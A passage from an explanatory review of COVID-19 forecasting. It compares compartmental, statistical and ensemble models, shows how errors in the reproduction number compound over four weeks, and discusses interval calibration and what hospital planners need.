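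ARGOX was tested on weekly deaths from July 2020 to October 2021. Averaged across the states and Washington, D.C., its error was 8% smaller than that of a flat forecast one week ahead and 21% smaller four weeks ahead. Its 95% intervals contained the observed deaths 88.2% of the time at one week, so deaths fell outside them more than twice as often as they should have.

Ma and Yang also compared their national forecasts with those of leading Hub teams. The table shows the average error in weekly deaths for some of the methods:

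| Method | Type | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMass-MechBayes | Compartmental | 926 | 1,631 |
| Hub ensemble | Combination | 966 | 1,780 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | Compartmental, with age groups and travel | 1,065 | 2,033 |
| ARGOX | Regression with search data | 1,184 | 2,907 |
| LANL-GrowthRate | Statistical | 1,246 | 3,097 |
| Flat forecast | Latest count persists | 1,370 | 3,576 |

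MechBayes's error was 22% smaller than ARGOX's one week ahead and 44% smaller four weeks ahead. This is more impressive because the MechBayes team submitted its forecasts in real time, while Ma and Yang computed ARGOX's afterwards. But Ma and Yang compared ARGOX only with the six best teams that had complete records, so the two compartmental models in the table are not typical of compartmental models in general.

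The two studies differ on whether the ensemble was better than a flat forecast one week ahead. They cover different periods and use different flat forecasts. Ma and Yang carried forward counts from *The New York Times* but scored the result against Johns Hopkins data, so differences between the two sources added to the flat forecast's error. Their one-week comparison therefore probably makes the other methods look better than they were.

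### Where transmission equations have helped

The best evidence for transmission equations comes from forecasts of deaths four weeks ahead. MechBayes clearly beat two statistical methods at that horizon. Its lead over ARGOX grew with the horizon, as expected if modelling the path from infection to death helps. ARGOX also used past cases, so having cases as an early signal of deaths does not fully explain the gap. Human correction of reporting errors may explain part of it. The equations alone were not enough, since other compartmental models of deaths did worse than the flat baseline in the Hub's evaluation.

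For deaths one week ahead, extending the recent trend worked about as well as the ensemble, and neural networks beat the hybrid AutoODE model. There is little reason to build a compartmental model for that purpose.

Transmission equations did not consistently improve case forecasts up to two weeks ahead. The Gaussian process did at least as well as the renewal models in six states, and ARIMA matched the SIR-based methods in two countries. The equations were most useful for preventing large errors in neural network forecasts, as in the steep rise of July 2020.

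The evidence is too thin to say whether compartmental models forecast weekly cases four weeks ahead better than statistical and machine-learning models. None of the direct comparisons here tests that target. The Hub's archive includes such forecasts, but they cannot isolate the effect of the equations. O'Dea and Drake's compartmental model beat the flat baseline at four weeks, but in one state and mostly during one large wave. The equations should matter most when a wave infects a large share of the population within a month, as Omicron did, but the six-state comparison and the 2021 test of fractional models both ended before Omicron arrived.

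## Why errors grow over four weeks and whether wider intervals help

Forecasts from all kinds of models generally became less accurate with each additional week. This is partly because any error in the estimated reproduction number, R, compounds as the epidemic spreads, and partly because R itself changes after the forecast date.

### How a small error in R grows

While few people are immune and R stays constant, the SIR equation for the number of infectious people has a simple solution:

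I(t) = I(0) × exp((R − 1) × γt)

With an average infectious period of seven days, γ is 1/7 per day, so 28 days multiply both the number of infectious people and the number of new infections per day by exp(4(R − 1)):

| R | After 7 days | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | × 0.90 | × 0.67 |
| 1.0 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 |
| 1.1 | × 1.1 | × 1.5 |
| 1.2 | × 1.2 | × 2.2 |
| 1.3 | × 1.3 | × 3.3 |

If a team estimates R at 1.2 when it is really 1.1, its forecast is 11% too high after one week and 49% too high after four. An error of 0.1 in R is easy to make because it corresponds to 1.4 percentage points of daily growth, and the standard error of the growth rate was 1.2 points in the earlier example of 21 days of noisy reports.

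Now suppose the team estimates R correctly at 1.2, but R changes after two weeks. New infections per day equal R × γ × I, so they jump in proportion to R on the day of the change and then grow or shrink at the new rate:

| R in weeks 1 and 2 | R in weeks 3 and 4 | New infections per day after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4 | × 3.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | × 2.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | × 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | × 0.67 |

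A team that holds R constant forecasts 2.2 in every row. That is 43% too low if R rises to 1.4 and more than three times too high if R falls to 0.8. The case reports up to the forecast date are the same in all four rows, so fitting them better would not help. Reporting delays reduce the effect somewhat, because some of the cases reported in the fourth week come from infections in the third.

### Whether forecasters can predict a turning point

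Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone can precisely forecast the peak or the end of an epidemic that is still spreading. Their abstract begins, "No, they can't." The argument runs as follows:

1. Infections grow or shrink exponentially, so small differences in the growth rate become large differences in numbers.
2. A lockdown slows growth gradually, and the curve bends whether or not growth will eventually stop.
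3. Data from before the peak are compatible with both outcomes.
4. More complete and precise data would not remove this ambiguity.
5. Forecasters can therefore give probabilities for different outcomes, but not a reliable date for the peak.

Their model adds a compartment, C, for susceptible people in confinement:

dS/dt = −βSI/N − qS + pC

dC/dt = qS − pC

dI/dt = βSI/N − (r + μ)I

People enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p (not the share of infections that are reported), while infectious people recover at rate r and die at rate μ. While few people have been infected, R falls from R0 towards R0 × p/(p + q). If that limit is below 1, the epidemic peaks and declines. If it is above 1, growth slows but continues until too few susceptible people remain to sustain it.

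Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's active cases (people diagnosed who had not yet recovered or died) up to March 29, 2020. They took March 11, when schools closed, as the start of confinement. In 26% of the posterior draws the epidemic peaked because of confinement, and in the other 74% it only slowed.

Active cases in Spain peaked around April 18. But the fit described the restrictions in force before March 30, when the government closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks. The peak therefore does not show that 26% was too low.

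The third step of the argument can be checked with the median values from the Spanish fit: β = 0.425, q = 0.062, p = 0.007 and r + μ = 0.021 per day. R ends up at about 2, so active cases keep growing by 2.2% a day. If p were 0.003 instead, R would end up just below 1. If both versions start with the same number of cases on March 11, they differ by only about 6% on March 29. Four weeks later they differ by about 59%, and cases are still growing in both. Cases peak in early June in the version with the lower p, but in the other they keep growing until susceptible people run short.

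The argument is therefore stronger for the date of a peak than for the number of cases in four weeks. A 59% difference is serious, but it is comparable to the typical error of the Forecast Hub's case forecasts at that horizon, and a forecaster could express it with a moderately wide interval. But the same two versions give opposite answers to the yes-or-no question of whether the epidemic will peak at all.

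The fitted values are not reliable estimates of the virus's biology. They imply an R0 of about 20 and an infectious period of 48 days, probably because people stayed on the list of active cases long after they had stopped infecting others. Castro and colleagues call such parameters "effective", meaning that they include the effects of whatever the model leaves out.

For the fourth step, they generated noise-free data from their own equations and fitted the model to the growing phase. The forecasts still diverged widely. The fit gave a 3% chance that the epidemic would come under control, although in this test it never would.

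This test is weaker evidence than it seems. In principle, noise-free data from known equations should determine four parameters almost exactly, but the prior for the noise rules out a perfect fit. Even when 30 days of data lie exactly on the curve, the prior implies an error of about 2.6% in each day's count. The test therefore shows only that errors of a few percent are enough to make the outcome uncertain. Real case reports have far larger errors, so the practical conclusion still holds.

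Castro and colleagues also fitted data that included the peak. The intervals narrowed, but the reported numbers still moved away from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. With data up to May 9, their estimates of when Spain would fall below 1,000 active cases spanned about three months.

All these intervals describe uncertainty about parameters that stay constant. Longer series and better priors can reduce that uncertainty, though Castro and colleagues found that adding data did not always do so. But past case counts contain little information about what a government will decide next week. The intervals in *Predictability* leave such decisions out, so they are too narrow in that respect.

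Chance in who infects whom adds uncertainty even when a forecaster knows every parameter. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* shows that in a simple random model of a declining outbreak, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds its mean when R is above about 0.4. This randomness matters when an outbreak starts from a few cases, but most of it averages out in a state with thousands of infections a day, so it cannot explain the large forecast errors in big states.

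### What constant parameters leave out

Many teams let R vary when fitting past data but held it constant when forecasting. *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting*, a supplement that classifies 61 of the Forecast Hub's models of deaths, reports that a large majority of the mechanistic ones carried their latest estimate of R forward. *Accurate long-range forecasting of COVID-19 mortality in the USA* describes constant conditions as a fair approximation for about a week, but not for four weeks or more.

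People respond to an epidemic by seeing fewer people or wearing masks, and they relax when the danger seems to pass. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* notes that most SEIR-type models still assume constant contact patterns. Governments also respond, often suddenly, as when Spain closed businesses. A forecaster may know of an announced policy without knowing how many people will comply or how much it will reduce transmission.

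A new variant can change R even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose R is 0.9 for the old variant and 1.8 for a new one, which accounts for 10% of infectious people. Overall, R is 0.99 and the epidemic looks flat. With a seven-day infectious period, a model that uses this single R forecasts a 4% fall in the number of infectious people over 28 days. The number actually triples, because the old variant shrinks by a third while the new one grows about 25-fold.

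Forecasters can foresee some of a new variant's effect if laboratories have already detected it and estimated its growth. Unexpected variants are a smaller problem over four weeks than over several months. In the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which collected projections for three months to a year ahead, an unanticipated variant invalidated the assumptions in half of the 14 published rounds. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) reports that these variants emerged an average of 22 weeks into the projection period.

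### Models in which people respond to risk

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, tested what happens when the model itself predicts the change in behaviour. Their model, SEIRb, has the four usual compartments, but transmission falls as the perceived risk of death rises:

β = β₀ × w / (1 + a × f)^c

Here w is the effect of the weather and f is the perceived risk, a delayed version of daily deaths per person. The parameters a and c set how strongly people respond. If c is 1 and a × f is 1, transmission is half its normal level. If deaths then triple and stay at that level, transmission eventually falls to a quarter of normal. The delay can be longer when deaths are falling than when they are rising, since people may take precautions faster than they give them up.

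The team fitted SEIRb separately to 53 states and territories on 46 weekly dates between May 2020 and March 2021, and forecast weekly deaths up to 20 weeks ahead. SEIRb beat a median ensemble of the Hub's models. It ranked among the ten best models at short horizons and second beyond five weeks. The team also ran versions that each lacked one feature. The version without the response to deaths did much worse than the ensemble and worse than most individual models.

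"State resetting" also improved forecasts up to about eight weeks ahead. Just before each forecast, the team reset the numbers of exposed and infectious people to match recent deaths and trends, so that past errors in the simulation did not carry over. Four weeks ahead, the Hub's compartmental models with some form of resetting had typical errors about 16% smaller than a flat forecast, while those without it did no better than the flat forecast. The models that reset their compartments may also have been better in other ways.

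People's response to risk also explains why a flat forecast is so hard to beat. When R is above 1, deaths rise until people become more careful and R falls. When R is well below 1, people relax as the danger recedes, and R rises again. R therefore tends to return towards 1, the value at which cases stay level. A model that holds R at 1.3 for a month misses this tendency, which a flat forecast happens to match.

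The SEIRb results call for some caution because the team built the model after the events and acknowledges that hindsight may have influenced its design. For each date, the team also included the following week's fitted parameters among the starting points for the search, although the fit itself used only earlier data. The team scored only central forecasts of deaths, so the study does not show how well SEIRb would have forecast cases or whether its intervals would have been calibrated.

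Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Behavioral-Epidemic Models Using COVID-19 Data*, compared three ways of representing behaviour in the same age-structured SEIR model. They forecast weekly deaths during the first wave in Chicago, New York, London, Madrid, Bogotá, Jakarta, Rio de Janeiro, Santiago and the South African province of Gauteng. Each forecast covered the next four weeks:

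| How the model represents behaviour | Median WIS relative to flat baseline | Forecasts that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible people move into and out of a cautious group as deaths change | 0.64 | Nearly 70% |
| Google mobility data set the number of contacts | 0.67 | 60% |
| A formula reduces transmission as deaths rise | 0.83 | 58% |

The mobility model needs next month's mobility data, which nobody has when making a forecast, so Gozzi and colleagues assumed that contacts would stay at the last observed level. In Chicago, New York and London, the mobility model was still significantly better than the model with a cautious group, but it was significantly worse in Bogotá, Gauteng and Madrid. The results for the two US cities therefore favour using observed mobility over modelling how people respond.

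The study did not include a model without behaviour, so it cannot show how much any of these methods improved the forecasts. It also used revised data from a single wave. All three models reproduced the shape of the wave in Santiago, but the estimate of R0 was 4.2 in the mobility model and below 1.9 in the other two. Models whose estimates of past transmission differ this much could easily give different predictions of the next change in behaviour.

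These studies are encouraging, as is the behaviour-coupled SEIR model that reduced errors in three of four states, but none of this work tested real-time forecasts of reported cases.

### Letting the transmission rate drift

A forecaster who cannot predict how R will change can still allow for the change in the intervals. Suppose the estimate of today's R has a standard error of 0.1, and R also moves up or down at random each week with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a seven-day infectious period, the 95% interval for the number of infectious people runs from the central forecast divided by the factor in this table to the central forecast multiplied by it:

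| Horizon | R uncertain but constant | R uncertain and drifting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 weeks | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 weeks | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 4 weeks | 2.2 | 3.8 |

Drift in R has little effect in the first week but a large one by the fourth, because an early change in R affects every later week. If R drifts like this and a team leaves the drift out, its 95% intervals contain the outcome 83% of the time one week ahead and 75% of the time four weeks ahead, even if it estimates everything else correctly.

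The size of the drift in R is hard to choose, and the MechBayes team left drift out of its forecasts to avoid very wide intervals. A compromise is to let R drift but pull it back towards 1, because people's response to risk probably moves it in that direction.

Plank, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, let R drift in their model for the 2025 winter season. They used a renewal model rather than a system of ODEs, but the same kind of drift would work in a compartmental model. Log R follows a Gaussian process with a long-run average of 0, which corresponds to an R of 1, and a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, a little under half of any gap between log R and 0 closes within 28 days.

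Plank and colleagues scored forecasts of daily COVID-19 cases from 20 weekly starting dates, each reaching 28 days ahead. The 95% intervals contained 99.5% of the reported counts, and the 50% intervals contained 60.9%. For hospital admissions, the intervals contained 97.7% and 61.1%. The intervals were therefore too wide, and the team calls the model "overly conservative".

About three of some 560 case counts fell outside the 95% intervals, when about 28 should have. But the forecasts overlap, and the season contains only about five separate 28-day periods. The season was also quiet, peaking at about 28 confirmed cases a day nationwide, mostly from tests in hospitals. With counts that low, daily noise has a standard deviation of about eight cases even if R is known exactly. The team chose the size of both the noise and the drift by eye.

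The same settings could have produced intervals that were too narrow in 2020. Under this model, an R of 1.5 is four standard deviations from the average, so it should almost never occur. In 2025, forecasts still lagged the rise at the start of the season, although most reported counts stayed inside the 95% intervals. Good or excessive coverage in one winter is therefore weak evidence that a model allows enough drift for the next large wave.

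### What happens to disagreement in an ensemble

Combining several models is another way to allow for unknown errors, but only some ways of combining them widen the interval when the models disagree. The Forecast Hub's standard ensemble took the median of the submitted forecasts at each quantile, so its 97.5% quantile was the median of all the teams' 97.5% quantiles.

A linear pool averages the probabilities instead. In effect, it picks one of the models at random and then draws a number from that model's forecast. *Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* gives its variance, which for equal weights is

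variance of the pool = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means

The second term grows when the models disagree. Suppose three teams forecast 600, 1,000 and 1,400 cases, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 100. The median ensemble has a 95% interval of about 800 to 1,200, which is the same width as each team's own interval and excludes two of the three central forecasts. The linear pool's interval is about 460 to 1,540. If all three teams forecast 1,000, the two methods give the same interval.

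*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* ties the choice between averaging quantiles and using a linear pool to the reason the models disagree. Averaging quantiles treats their differences as sampling error, which should cancel out. A linear pool treats them as real uncertainty about how the epidemic works, which fits month-ahead case forecasts better when teams make different assumptions about behaviour or a new variant. But if every team extends the same recent trend, the models agree and the pooled interval is no wider than the individual ones.

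The Hub switched from means to medians in July 2020 because one extreme forecast can distort a mean. Teams sometimes submitted extreme forecasts because of software errors, wrong assumptions or faulty data, as Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) explain in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. A linear pool would also be vulnerable unless someone screened out these forecasts. Screening is risky because a lone forecast that correctly predicts exponential growth can look as extreme as one caused by a software error.

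### Trained and untrained ensembles

An untrained ensemble gives every model equal weight. A trained ensemble gives more weight to models that have done well recently. In Ray and colleagues' main version, the ten best models of the previous 12 weeks received weights proportional to

exp(−θ × relative WIS)

A θ of 0 gives every model equal weight, and a larger θ gives the best models more weight. Each week, the team reset θ to the value that would have worked best over the previous 12 weeks.

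The researchers settled on the methods by May 3, 2021, and then tested them without further changes on forecasts made up to March 14, 2022, a period that included the Delta and Omicron waves. For deaths, training improved the average WIS. The method gave high weights to Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, whose forecasts were consistently good. For cases, training made the forecasts worse, and the average WIS in the states was about 2,400 cases higher than the untrained median ensemble's.

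In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It then forecast continued growth as the wave began to fade, and within weeks it had the worst score. The trained ensemble increased the weight it gave Karlen-pypm just as that model's forecasts were failing. In January 2022, JHUAPL-Bucky similarly captured the rise of Omicron and then overshot the peak.

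Evaluators cannot score a four-week forecast until four weeks have passed, and by then the epidemic may have entered a different phase, in which different models do well. Ray and colleagues later found that capping any one model's weight at 20% or 30% greatly improved the trained case forecasts, mainly near peaks. They found this in hindsight, so it is less convincing than the planned test. In Europe, where many teams covered only a few countries, training worsened forecasts of both cases and deaths.

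Neither method reliably produced calibrated intervals. The case ensembles' forecasts tended to be too low, and the death ensembles' intervals tended to be too narrow. The median ensembles' 95% intervals were usually about as wide as those of a typical contributing model, so if most teams' intervals are too narrow, the ensemble's usually will be too.

### Wider intervals in the Scenario Modeling Hub

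The Scenario Modeling Hub used a linear pool to combine projections from 13 models, most of them compartmental. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths under four scenarios, such as high or low vaccine uptake. From the fourth round, the organisers excluded the highest and lowest values from the pool.

To judge the models separately from the scenarios, Howerton and colleagues scored only plausible weeks. They dropped all weeks after an unanticipated variant had reached half of infections, and then kept the scenarios closest to what had happened with vaccination and variants. This left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week:

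| Target | Ensemble: coverage of 95% intervals | Median individual model: coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

For cases, the typical model's intervals missed 12 times as often as they should have, and the ensemble's missed about four times as often. The trimmed pool also scored better than a median of the same models' quantiles, so combining models does not fully explain the improvement. This is good evidence that keeping the disagreement between models makes intervals reflect uncertainty more accurately.

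The 79% coverage is still well short of 95%, and the evaluators selected the weeks it describes afterwards. A health official reading the projections at the time could not have known which scenario would come closest or when a new variant would arrive. But these projections ran for months, so their coverage cannot be compared directly with the coverage of four-week forecasts.

Even with wider intervals, the pool did not predict changes of direction well. Its median correctly classified the trend as rising, flat or falling in 43% of plausible cases, no better than the Forecast Hub's four-week ensemble. The pool's median identified only 24% of increases. Its 95th percentile identified 46% but classified flat periods less accurately.

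In the first Omicron rounds, however, the projections of cases and admissions scored better than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, even though the Hub's forecasts used more recent data for most of the period. Howerton and colleagues point out that early data from South Africa had informed the scenarios and that behaviour was relatively stable. So the teams had useful information about how transmission would change, as well as wide intervals.

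### What a hospital planner needs

Suppose a hospital admits 100 COVID-19 patients a week, can cope with 200, and has an estimate for R of 1.1. Ignoring the delay between infection and admission, the central forecast for four weeks ahead is about 150. With the same uncertainties as in the drift example, the planner gets these figures:

| | R uncertain but constant | R uncertain and drifting |
|---|---|---|
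| 95% interval | 68 to 327 | 39 to 564 |
| Chance of more than 200 admissions | 23% | 33% |
| Number with a 10% chance of being exceeded | 249 | 356 |

The second interval is still useful to the planner, even though it ranges from a nearly empty ward to more than five times the current admissions. It gives a one-in-three chance of exceeding capacity, so the planner can arrange extra staff or prepare to postpone operations.

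If being one bed short is nine times as bad as having one bed idle, the planner should prepare for the number of admissions that has a 10% chance of being exceeded. A forecast that ignores drift in R puts that number at 249. If R does drift, preparing for 249 leaves a 22% chance of having too few beds, more than twice what the planner intended. A forecast that allows for drift puts the number at 356, but if R does not drift, the planner pays for about 100 admissions' worth of capacity that will almost certainly stand idle.

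Widening every interval by the same factor would raise coverage in growing waves, where case forecasts failed most often, but it would also make forecasts needlessly vague in quiet weeks. Ray and colleagues suggest weighting the models in an ensemble according to recent trends, so that the more reliable models in each phase count for more. That would require data from several waves, which forecasters don't have at the start of a pandemic.

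A forecast that scores poorly can still be useful for some decisions. The Scenario Modeling Hub's projections in mid-2021 missed the size and timing of the Delta wave, but they indicated that a resurgence was likely. A hospital could have used that information to postpone closing its COVID-19 ward, but not to decide how many beds to staff in a particular week.
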